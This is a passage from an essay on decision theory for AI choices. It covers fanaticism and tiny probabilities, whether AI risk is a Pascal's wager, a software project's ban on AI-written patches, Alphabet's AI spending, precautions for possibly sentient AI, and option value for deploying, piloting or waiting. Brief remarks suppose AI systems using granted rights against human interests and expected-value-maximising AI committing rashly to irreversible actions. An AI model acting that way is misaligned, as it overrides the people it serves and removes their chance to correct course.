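Each exchange looks like a bargain, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value gambles has one of three unwelcome features. *Reckless* theories, roughly what others call fanatical, rank the last ticket above the first. *Timid* theories imply that at some point in such a series, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in probability. *Non-transitive* theories allow each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

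The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that past some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. This has odd results. A person who is timid about saving lives might rank a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. But she could get from the first gamble to the second in a thousand steps, each of which multiplies the number saved by ten in a case with a 9.9 per cent chance and gives up one life in a case with a 0.1 per cent chance. It is hard to find a step she should refuse. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people here depend on how much good exists elsewhere. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would count for little if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies.

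A reckless chooser must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff, which brings back Pascal's original wager with all its problems. Even someone who thinks recklessness is probably mistaken will choose recklessly if she gives it any credence at all and deals with her uncertainty about the right theory by calculating expected utilities.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts it anyway. His opening example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by buying malaria nets or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He too finds the second choice counterintuitive, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million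 chance. In another study, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These experiments show that people round small probabilities to zero when they shouldn't. They are weaker evidence about probabilities like one in a quadrillion, where rounding to zero may do no harm.

Some philosophers try to avoid taking sides. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, allows for preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's tickets in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by arguing that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. That is reasonable for someone promised an enormous reward in a dark alley, but less helpful to a government, which has to explain why it relied on the calculation in one case and not in another.

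### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton proposes a more direct remedy: treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. In Wilkinson's account, Monton argues that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of gambles because the gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks moral choices are different because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and luck can average out across them. His reply seems weaker for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to make the later decisions.

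The harder question is how to apply a threshold, because the result depends on how finely outcomes are described. If the chance of "ten more years of happy life" is one half, it is far above any threshold. But those years could go in an enormous number of slightly different ways, each extremely improbable, and a person who listed them separately would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version they call tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme results, good and bad, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but the resulting theory is still timid and has the odd consequences of timidity.

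The philosopher Nick Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. People with limited time can't calculate with perfect precision, so any rule they follow must allow a margin of error, and an outcome whose probability is within that margin of zero may count as impossible. Wilkinson answers that the margin would itself need a margin. If people may ignore anything below one in a billion, they may also ignore anything below two in a billion, then three, and eventually everything.

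Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also mislead when a large risk is divided into small ones. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored any risk below one in 100,000 would never look. If she crossed once a day for fifty years, her chance of a serious injury would be about 14 per cent. An AI company that judged every small update to its systems separately could make the same mistake, dismissing each risk as negligible while the total grew. People who use a threshold therefore need to apply it to the whole policy, which requires deciding what the whole policy includes.

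### Are AI wagers of this kind?

People already take precautions against risks of around one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Even so, airliners can fly on one engine if the other fails, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators. Astronomers look for asteroids that could wipe out civilisation, although the chance that one will hit the Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million. An argument that airlines spend too much on safety would have to weigh costs against benefits, because the small probability alone would not settle the question.

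The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are usually far higher. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is within ten years, give answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Its author, when pressed, says perhaps 1 per cent. The essay notes that the answers run high because the people who look for jobs in AI safety are those who have concluded that AI will soon kill everyone. But even if correcting for this meant dividing the 10 per cent by a thousand, the result would be 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the risk that airlines guard against.

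The problem of very small probabilities hardly applies to the software project, because nobody thinks the chance that AI-written code contains hidden defects is as low as one in a quadrillion. Whether or not the maintainers accept fanaticism, they can accept or reject the wager argument for their ban depending on the costs they face.

People may also call an argument a Pascal's mugging because its conclusion is inconvenient, even when the probability involved is not small. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* reports that readers applied the label to an argument about insect suffering that relied on a probability of 10 per cent. Its author has never heard anyone apply it to the claim that the war in Ukraine is bad partly because it could turn nuclear, and suspects that people use the label when an argument would require them to change how they live.

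A better version of the charge, suggested by a reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety, is that one person can change the risk of extinction only by a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk itself is substantial. That is true of most individuals, but a single vote in an election with ten million voters also has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. Voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects millions of people, and the number affected grows roughly as fast as the chance of deciding the election shrinks. The charge doesn't apply to governments and large AI companies, which can change the risk a good deal.

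The charge does apply to arguments that need astronomical numbers to work. An example is the claim that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the far future outweighs everything else because septillions of beings may live in it. The essay rejects this reasoning as firmly as it rejects the charge against ordinary concern about AI. Besides being tiny, the probability is poorly supported. The asteroid estimate is tiny too, but it draws on the record of past impacts and decades of observation. A figure like one in a sextillion for an AI policy has no comparable evidence behind it and could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion.

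### Rival gods and rival catastrophes

Pascal's table has only two columns, one for a world with God and one for a world without. Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that an imam could argue in the same way for Islam. Later critics have made the same point with Mormons, Anabaptists and worshippers of Odin, and some have invented gods to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a "perverse master", proposed by Martin, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The many-gods objection is that if each of these gods has some chance of existing, the argument supports incompatible religions.

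Pascal's defenders usually answer that some gods are more probable than others. Schlesinger proposes that when several bets have infinite expected value, the bettor should choose the most probable god. Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them, while Lycan and Schlesinger favour a perfect God because that is the simplest hypothesis. Good or not, these arguments require the bettor to use reason to judge which god is more likely, though the bettor began by saying that reason could decide nothing.

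Manson extends this problem from religion to policy. He objects to the precautionary principle because a remedy might itself lead to catastrophe. Imagined catastrophes take the place of gods, and each has a rival catastrophe that would strike the people who took precautions against the first. A maintainer could imagine that accepting one AI-written patch lets in a flaw that eventually brings down civilisation, but she could as easily imagine that the patch contains the only fix for such a flaw.

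One might expect the two stories to cancel out, leaving the maintainer to decide on ordinary grounds. Yudkowsky points out why this is too quick. Infinite payoffs are all the same size, so it is easy to say that they cancel, but finite ones cancel only if the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose a septillion lives are at stake in both stories. If the first has a probability of three in a sextillion and the second two in a sextillion, then:

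expected lives lost by accepting rather than refusing = (3 − 2) × 10^−21 × 10^24 = 1,000

A thousand lives against accepting the patch would outweigh everything else the maintainer has to consider about it. But swapping the two probabilities gives a thousand lives in favour of accepting it, and no evidence she could get would show which way round is right. Whether the calculation favours accepting or rejecting the patch depends on a difference between the probabilities that nobody can estimate.

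Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about this step. One asked why refusing to pay the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third replied that someone telling an outrageous story for profit isn't a typical speaker. These are sensible points about evidence, but none is strong enough to settle a comparison at the twenty-first decimal place.

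People who compare many options tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated, a bias called the optimizer's curse. The overestimate is likely to be larger when the options are more speculative. Someone who searches thousands of improbable scenarios for the one with the highest expected value will therefore probably choose the one they have overestimated most.

When the probabilities are substantial, rival possibilities can be estimated and compared. If a maintainer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI-written patches would add a serious security hole within a year, and a 5 per cent chance that refusing them would leave an equally serious one open, she can check both figures. She can look at what happened in projects that accepted such patches, and count the known holes in her own project that are waiting for a fix. Her estimates may be several percentage points out without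 changing which risk is larger. The many-gods objection is therefore strongest against wagers that also depend on tiny probabilities.

### Refusing AI and investing in it early

Rival wagers about AI can be plausible. Suppose a second group of maintainers wants the project to invest in AI early by paying for tools, training reviewers and rebuilding the tests around them. They agree that nobody knows how good AI will be. They argue that if it turns out poor, the project will have wasted some time and can drop the tools, but if it turns out good and the project isn't ready, contributors and users will leave for another project that is. Their argument has the same four premises as the argument for the ban, but it supports the opposite policy.

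| Loss in units | AI turns out good | AI turns out poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse AI, according to its supporters** | 1 | 0 |
| **Refuse AI, according to its opponents** | 9 | 0 |
| **Invest early, according to its supporters** | 0 | 1 |
| **Invest early, according to its opponents** | 0 | 9 |

Each group assigns the small loss to its own policy and the large loss to the other. For the supporters of refusal, the break-even probability of poor AI is still 10 per cent. For the supporters of investment, it is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. Both groups could therefore put the chance of poor AI at 40 per cent, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. If both large losses are real, the asymmetry disappears and the break-even probability is 50 per cent. The maintainers then have to judge how likely AI is to be good, which both wagers were meant to make unnecessary.

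Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors on a call in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing" for the company. He argued that over-investing would cost little because surplus infrastructure would have a long useful life and Alphabet could put it to other uses.

Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on servers and data centres, rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $52 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, was 48 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. On those figures Alphabet had not over-invested by early 2026, and a company that had invested less would have missed a good deal of business.

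This supports Pichai's judgement, but it supports the wager less clearly. The growth in sales is evidence that customers want the product, and Alphabet could now defend its spending on that basis without appealing to asymmetric costs. Its annual spending has also more than tripled since 2024. A company that can easily absorb surplus data centres when it spends $50 billion a year may find that much harder at $180 billion, so the claim that over-investing is cheap needs new support each time the budget rises. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that there was some irrationality in the AI boom and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if it collapsed.

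Alphabet would lose less by under-investing if Microsoft and Amazon also held back. When every company reasons that falling behind is the worse mistake, each one's spending gives the others more reason to spend, and together they may build far more than any of them would have thought wise. The software project and Alphabet face different losses, so they can reasonably choose opposite policies even if they hold the same view of AI quality.

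### Cheap protections for AI that may be sentient

Some people use a wager argument on behalf of AI systems themselves. A *sentient* being has experiences that feel good or bad to it, and many philosophers hold that any such being deserves moral consideration. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, sets out the argument that treating sentient AI systems as insentient may cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting insentient ones wastes some resources. The first mistake looks much worse, so under a precautionary principle, any system with a significant chance of being sentient should get protections that take few resources. Anthropic took a step of this kind in August 2025, when it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

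Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by about 2035. Yet they doubt that people can simply err on the side of caution. That approach works, they argue, when one mistake is clearly worse than the other, as it plausibly is for animals. With AI, both mistakes could be grave. People already fail to care properly for eight billion humans, and protecting a still larger number of machines could divert resources from them. If people also gave AI systems legal and political rights, the systems might use those rights against human interests. (Some writers think that neglecting AI systems would be the more dangerous course, so even the direction of this risk is in dispute.)

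Suppose that protecting an AI system loses 1 unit of value if the system is not sentient, and that leaving it unprotected loses 99 units if it is. The break-even probability of sentience is then 1 per cent. The number of systems, which supporters of precaution often stress, does not change this threshold, because both losses grow in proportion to it. It does affect whether the protection is cheap. At a dollar per system, protecting a thousand systems takes very little money, but protecting a billion costs a billion dollars, and at some point the money has to come from something important.

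The probability is harder to estimate than the costs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests taking precautions when it would be irresponsible to ignore the chance that a system is sentient. McClelland objects that scientists disagree about what the signs of consciousness are, and about whether the signs they use for animals are evidence of consciousness in a machine. He argues that any estimate will therefore have such a wide margin of error that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on. He doesn't expect estimates to improve much, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation in a way that other subjects do not.

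Another response is to avoid creating systems that might be conscious. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on developing them. This would make protections for such systems unnecessary, but people would still have to agree on which systems might be conscious. Some researchers say they can confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, and others say they can't.

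McClelland's solution is to ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, a question researchers can answer with evidence. A system needs both consciousness and such states to suffer. Researchers can look for the states without settling whether the system is conscious, just as they can rule out colour experience in sharks, which cannot distinguish colours, without settling whether sharks have any experience. He recommends that developers avoid building systems with these states. Testing for them is still difficult, since a language model may have learned from human writing to respond as if it had preferences, but he expects research to reduce this uncertainty.

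How much McClelland's proposal would sacrifice depends on whether advanced AI needs states of this kind. If it does, avoiding them would mean giving up the benefits of that AI. McClelland acknowledges the possibility and puts the burden of proof on critics to show that progress requires these states. Until someone produces evidence on the question, the claim that avoiding them sacrifices little remains an assumption.

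## The value of keeping a choice open

The break-even formula treats a decision as final, but people who can drop a stance later will choose again when they know more. A reversible choice is therefore worth more than its one-shot payoff, because they can continue if the news is good and change course if it is bad.

Economists first worked out this extra value for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who could develop a natural area later if it was preserved now, but could not restore it once it was developed. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the value of the wilderness should count an additional benefit from preserving it. This benefit, called quasi-option value, is the extra value of not committing yet that comes from being able to act on later information. Claude Henry published a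 similar result the same year. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed how quasi-option value relates to the value of information in general, and found that some conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that keeping a choice open has value only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. If a planner could build in a valley and later restore it at no cost, she could build now and change her mind. If she could learn nothing by waiting, she would face the same decision next year with the same evidence.

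### A firm rebuilds its support desk

Suppose a firm can rebuild its customer-support desk around today's AI. It would let most of its staff go and redesign its procedures, and it could not undo the change. The rebuild is worth 20 units if AI proves good and −10 if AI proves poor, and the firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

value of rebuilding now = ½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = 5

Since 5 is more than zero, an ordinary cost-benefit test favours going ahead. But the firm could wait a year. Waiting would reduce the gain by 2 units, so a later rebuild would be worth 18 if AI is good and still −10 if it is poor. The value of waiting depends on what the firm learns in the meantime.

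value of waiting and learning nothing = ½ × 18 + ½ × (−10) = 4

value of waiting and learning the truth = ½ × 18 + ½ × 0 = 9

The second calculation includes a zero because a firm that learns that AI is poor keeps its old desk. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two results, 9 − 4 = 5. Waiting to learn how good AI is is worth 9 and rebuilding now is worth 5, so the firm should wait, even though the rebuild passes the ordinary test.

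Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the firm should wait if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the value of rebuilding now. The simple option value is the value of still being able to rebuild after waiting and learning nothing, which here is 4. The quasi-option value and the value of rebuilding now are both 5, so waiting is better by 4. Comparing only those two values could wrongly suggest that the firm should be indifferent.

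Those 4 units are also the option value as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined it in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It is the value of the best plan when the firm may wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must decide now or never. Economists disagreed for some years about whether the two measures were the same. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares them on an example from the 1994 book. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 for ever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

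| Value (factory figures rounded) | Support desk | Widget factory |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 5 | 600 |
| **Wait and learn nothing** | 4 | 545 |
| **Wait and learn the truth** | 9 | 773 |
| **Quasi-option value** | 5 | 227 |
| **Dixit and Pindyck's option value** | 4 | 173 |

The factory's owner expects a profit of 600 from building at once, but she should still wait a year. Dixit and Pindyck's measure and the quasi-option value both lead to that decision if she uses each with its own rule. Traeger thinks the first is simpler for making the decision, and that the second better shows how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning.

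The support desk example also shows how reversibility affects a wager argument. If the firm had to decide once and for all, refusing AI would give up 20 if AI is good and save 10 if it is poor. With *c* = 20 and *L* = 10 in the formula *c* / (*c* + *L*), the break-even probability that AI is poor is 20/30, or about 67 per cent. If the firm can wait a year and then learn whether AI is good or poor, waiting gives up only 2 if AI is good and still saves 10 if it is poor. The break-even probability falls to 2/12, or about 17 per cent, because the firm weighs the same possible harm against the loss from a year's delay rather than the loss from never using AI.

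The reduction is this large only if the firm actually learns the truth. Suppose it has only a chance *q* of learning the truth by the end of the year, and otherwise will still think the odds are even. At even odds, waiting is worth 4 + 5*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 20 per cent. If the firm expects another year of conflicting reports about AI, it should rebuild now. People who recommend waiting therefore need a reason to expect useful evidence before the wait is over, and their own stance may affect how much evidence appears.

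The firm should also rebuild now if it can undo the rebuild cheaply. If it could restore its old desk after a year of poor AI, and so lose *r* units in all instead of 10, rebuilding now would be worth ½ × 20 − ½ × *r*. This is more than 9, the value of waiting to learn the truth, whenever *r* is below 2. The value of keeping a choice open is therefore a reason to prefer whichever act is easier to undo, and sometimes that is adopting AI early. Sundar Pichai made an argument of this kind when he said that Alphabet could put surplus data centres to other uses.

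The 9 units from waiting are an expected value, and a system that included next year's decision in its calculation would count them in full. Some writers nevertheless treat quasi-option value as an objection to maximising expected value. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value would commit too readily to irreversible actions, because the calculation treats each decision as a single event. That criticism is fair when the calculation leaves out later decisions.

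### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

The firm in the example learns everything at once, but information usually arrives gradually and never settles the matter, so a firm needs to know how good a project must look before it should stop waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's approach, known as real options, compares an opportunity to invest with a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A holder who uses the option gives up the chance to see where the price goes next before deciding. A firm that commits to an irreversible project likewise gives up the chance to learn more first, and should count the value of that chance as part of the project's cost.

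Let *C* be the cost of the project, which the firm cannot recover, and *V* the present value of its benefits, which rises and falls unpredictably. On the ordinary test the firm invests as soon as *V* exceeds *C*. With the option to wait, it should invest only when *V* reaches a higher level, *V*\*:

*V*\* = *β* / (*β* − 1) × *C*

The number *β* is greater than 1 and is the positive solution of this equation:

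½ *σ*² *β* (*β* − 1) + *αβ* − *ρ* = 0

Here *ρ* is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, *α* is the expected growth rate of *V*, and *σ* is the volatility of *V*, meaning how widely its yearly percentage changes spread around their average. Greater volatility makes *β* smaller and so raises *V*\*.

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) gives an example in which the discount rate is 5 per cent, the volatility is 20 per cent and *V* has no expected growth. *β* is then 2.16, so the firm should wait until the benefits are about 1.86 times the cost. At 10 per cent volatility the formula gives a multiple of 1.37, and at 40 per cent it gives 3.30. With no volatility and no growth the multiple is 1, which is the ordinary test.

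Dixit and colleagues explain the rule by comparing the firm with a shop setting a price. A shop that charges more earns more on each sale but sells less. A firm that sets a higher threshold for *V* earns more when it invests but will probably wait longer, and discounting makes a later profit worth less. The best threshold balances the bigger profit against the delay.

The formula applies only to the part of a project's cost that the firm can't recover. A firm that can cancel its monthly AI subscription needs no such margin on the subscription, although it may need one on the cost of retraining its staff. The basic version also assumes that the opportunity will still be there later, so a firm that might lose its customers to a faster rival should accept a lower multiple. Few firms have any record from which to estimate *σ*, the volatility of an AI project's benefits, so a firm that quotes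 an exact multiple for its AI plans is probably guessing at it. The formula is still useful as a warning that the margin can be large.

A higher threshold does not always mean a later investment. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*, Wong (2020) notes that most economists have found that uncertainty discourages investment. Heuses Sarkar's 2000 result to note that the effect does not always run in the same direction. A more volatile project has to reach a higher value before the firm should invest, but its value also moves faster, so it may get there sooner.

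### Deploy, pilot or wait

The support-desk firm could also try AI on a small scale without committing to the full rebuild. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) compares this option with full deployment and with waiting. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the issues the paper discusses. The paper is theoretical, and he chose its numbers to illustrate the model.

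The model covers two periods, say this year and next year. Let *m* be the quality of AI this year and *M* its unknown quality next year. Let *k* be the firm's ability to use AI, which includes having its data in order and knowing how to check the output. A year of using AI then earns the firm *k* × *m*. Full deployment has a sunk cost of *I*. The discount factor *δ* converts next year's amounts to their value today, and E[ ] means the expected value of the quantity in brackets.

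value of deploying now = *k* × *m* − *I* + *δ* × (*k* + *d*) × (*m* + *s* × (E[*M*] − *m*))

value of waiting = *δ* × E[max(*k* × *M* − *I*, 0)]

value of a pilot = −*b* + *δ* × E[max((*k* + *e*) × *M* − *I*, 0)]

A firm that deploys now pays *I* and earns something this year. It also learns by doing, which adds *d* to its ability. But it has built its system around this year's models, so next year it captures only a share *s* of any improvement in AI. A firm that waits earns nothing this year, sees how good AI has become, and deploys only if that is profitable, so its payoff next year cannot fall below zero. A firm that runs a pilot pays a small cost *b* and has the same choice next year, with its ability increased by *e*.

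If the quality of next year's AI becomes harder to predict but stays the same on average, waiting and piloting both become more valuable, because the firm can deploy if the AI turns out very good and decline if it turns out poor. The value of deploying now stays the same, because a firm that has already committed must accept either outcome.

Tewari's most surprising result is that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay deploying it. When the expected quality of next year's AI rises by a small amount, the value of deploying now rises in proportion to *s* × (*k* + *d*), and the value of waiting rises in proportion to *k* times the probability that deploying next year will be profitable. If *s* is low and that probability is high, the value of waiting rises more. For example, a firm locked into an old system might get a fifth of the improvement, while a firm that waited could get all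 of it.

In Tewari's numerical examples, *k* is 0.8, *m* is 1, *I* is 2 and *δ* is 0.95. Deployment adds 0.2 to the firm's ability, and a pilot costs 0.12 and adds 0.4.

| Expected quality of AI next year | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
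| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Waiting is not the best option in any of these rows, though Tewari finds that it is when expected progress is slow and neither deploying nor piloting would cover its cost. When the expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the captured share is 20 per cent, the value of deploying rises by 0.114, that of waiting by 0.146 and that of the pilot by 0.609. The range of possible outcomes also widens between these rows, which helps waiting and piloting. Faster progress also makes immediate deployment harder to justify. To make deploying better than the pilot, the system has to capture more than about 48 per cent of the improvement when the expected quality is 1.8, and more than about 73 per cent when it is 2.4.

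A pilot beats waiting only if it costs less than the value it adds to next year's decision. In the second row, a firm that has merely waited needs AI to reach a quality of 2.5 before deployment is worthwhile, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A firm that has run the pilot needs only about 1.67, since 1.2 × 1.67 is also about 2. That difference is worth 0.223 today, so a pilot costing 0.12 is worth running. A pilot isn't worth its cost if the firm learns nothing from it that it can use with next year's models, even if the demonstration is impressive. Tewari therefore recommends pilots that answer lasting questions, such as how to measure the quality of the output and which cases need human judgement. He also wants the firm to decide beforehand which results would lead it to deploy and which would lead it to stop.

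The figures are based on the assumption, favourable to pilots, that a pilot teaches the firm twice as much as full deployment does. Tewari himself says that deployment may teach more, because the firm sees how AI performs in real work. If both added 0.2 to the firm's ability, the pilot in the second row would be worth about −0.045 and waiting would be the best choice. In the fourth row, the pilot would still be best, at about 0.33. The case for a pilot is therefore fairly robust when the firm expects rapid progress, but with slower progress it depends on how much the firm can learn from a pilot.

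The model leaves out competitors and assumes the firm knows in advance how much it will learn. It also ends after the second year, so a firm that deploys late has only one year to recover the full cost. More years would raise all three values and could change their order. As evidence that firms value waiting, Tewari cites a 2026 working paper by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. They interpret this as firms waiting to see what AI would do, which fits the theory, though the firms may have had other reasons to spend less.

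Bonzini's proposal to let AI help with QEMU's tests, documentation and small fixes resembles a pilot. In Tewari's model, its value as a pilot depends on whether what maintainers learn from small patches also applies to core code. If reviewing a 20-line fix teaches them little about reviewing a large change, the proposal may still be worthwhile for the help it brings, but it does not prepare them for the bigger decision.

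### When the precaution is hard to undo

In the examples so far, adopting AI is the irreversible act, so caution keeps the choice open. The environmental economists who first reasoned this way similarly concluded that people should pollute less now if the damage is permanent and they will know more later. But a protective policy can also be an irreversible commitment.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of power companies that have to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from coal smoke. If scientists later find that the pollution did little harm, the companies cannot get their money back, which is a reason to wait before requiring scrubbers. Permanent damage is a reason to act at once, because later action cannot undo it. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits ignores both considerations. It favours the policy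 too much by ignoring that the cost is sunk, and too little by ignoring that the damage is permanent.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the same conflict for pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. A society that expects to learn more might emit less now, in case the damage proves severe, or spend less on pollution-control equipment, in case it proves unnecessary. According to Pindyck's summary, faster learning calls for lower emissions today if none of the policy's cost is sunk, but could call for either higher or lower emissions if part of the cost is sunk.

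Pindyck's model shows how strong the case for delay can be. A policy costing $2 billion would permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year, and the pollutant breaks down at 2 per cent a year. If the harm per ton were certain to stay constant, the policy would be worth adopting whenever that harm exceeded $16 a year. But the harm may rise or fall, and with a volatility of 20 per cent the threshold doubles to $32. Adopting the policy immediately would bring a net benefit of about $0.5 billion, while the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion. At a volatility of 40 per cent, the threshold is almost $60.

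In Pindyck's model, uncertainty raises the threshold even if pollution is permanent. If the pollutant never broke down, his formula would put the threshold at about $21 with uncertainty and about $11 without it, so uncertainty would still roughly double it. This is because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting another month adds only one more month of pollution. Pindyck admits that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. The result also depends on harm building up gradually, so it would not apply to a danger for which one more month of inaction could bring most of the harm, as some people fear from advanced AI.

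The maintainers' ban illustrates the same conflict. Suppose they will know after a year whether AI-written code is good, and will then switch to the better policy. A needless year of the ban does 1 unit of harm if they can simply lift it, but 6 if contributors who work with AI have left and won't come back. A year of accepting poor code does 9 units of harm if the defects stay in the program permanently, but 2 if the maintainers can find and remove them. The formula *c* / (*c* + *L*) gives four break-even probabilities.

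| Break-even probability of poor code | They can remove the defects (2) | The defects stay (9) |
|---|---|---|
| **They can lift the ban cleanly (1)** | 33% | 10% |
| **Contributors leave for good (6)** | 75% | 40% |

Permanent defects lower the threshold for a ban, and a permanent loss of contributors raises it. When both kinds of damage are permanent, the threshold is 40 per cent, higher than when both are easy to repair. A maintainer who puts the chance of poor code at 30 per cent should support the ban only if the defects would stay and the contributors would not leave. Someone who argues for precaution because harm from AI would be irreversible therefore also needs to consider what the precaution itself would make irreversible, which can include institutions and habits as well as money.

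### Does the prospect of learning call for more caution?

Expecting to know more later is not always a reason to be more careful now, even when a precaution is easy to reverse. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two imagined societies that use a product which may prove harmful. The harm comes later and grows with the total amount used. Both societies have the same beliefs about the danger, but only one expects to learn more from research before it decides how much to use in the second period. The question is whether that society should use less of the product now.

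Expecting better information about a product's danger has two opposing effects on how much of it a society uses today. The society can match its later use to the real danger, so it expects to be better off later and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its later use will also depend on what the research finds, which makes its future exposure to the danger more uncertain. People who worry about an uncertain future set something aside for it, in this case by using less of the product today.

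The stronger effect depends on two features of people's preferences. *Risk aversion* is how much people dislike a gamble compared with a sure amount of the same expected size. *Prudence* is how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. If *v*(*x*) is the utility of consuming the amount *x*, economists measure both from its successive derivatives:

absolute risk aversion = −*v*″ / *v*′

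absolute prudence = −*v*‴ / *v*″

Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information justifies less use today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. That condition is also sufficient for a widely used family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with just two possible levels of harm. Outside these cases, the prospect of learning more can justify more or less caution, depending on the risk.

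In the most common version of the utility function, one number, *γ*, measures risk aversion relative to the level of consumption. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*x* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x*. The condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion becomes *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. A person with *γ* = 1 is indifferent to an even gamble that would either double or halve everything she consumes. So in this model, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for precaution only for people who would take that gamble. More risk-averse people, who may already have good reason to be careful, should take slightly less precaution when they expect to learn more. Published estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't show which group most people belong to.

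In the numerical example, going from no information to the most informative case reduces first-period use from 10 units to 4 when *γ* is 0.5. If people cannot remove what has built up, use falls below 2. When *γ* is 2 and people can remove it, better information increases first-period use. If they cannot, the effect is ambiguous, because irreversibility favours caution while the attitude to risk favours delay. Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility gives people a reason to keep more options open when they are more uncertain, but conclude that the general rule has "a weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh it.

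The condition also depends on how people learn. Gollier (2002) models people who learn how frequent a loss is by seeing whether it happens. In that model, uncertainty about the risk calls for more prevention at the start only if prudence is *less* than twice risk aversion, which is the opposite condition. In AI-written code, hidden defects accumulate with each patch the maintainers accept, as the harm does in the 2000 model, but the maintainers also learn from whether defects come to light, as people do in the 2002 model. They therefore can't decide whether to be stricter this year just from knowing that they will understand AI better next year. The support-desk firm could draw a clear conclusion because it cared only about expected value, faced an all-or-nothing choice, and could not reverse the rebuild.

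## How a stance that looks reversible becomes hard to reverse

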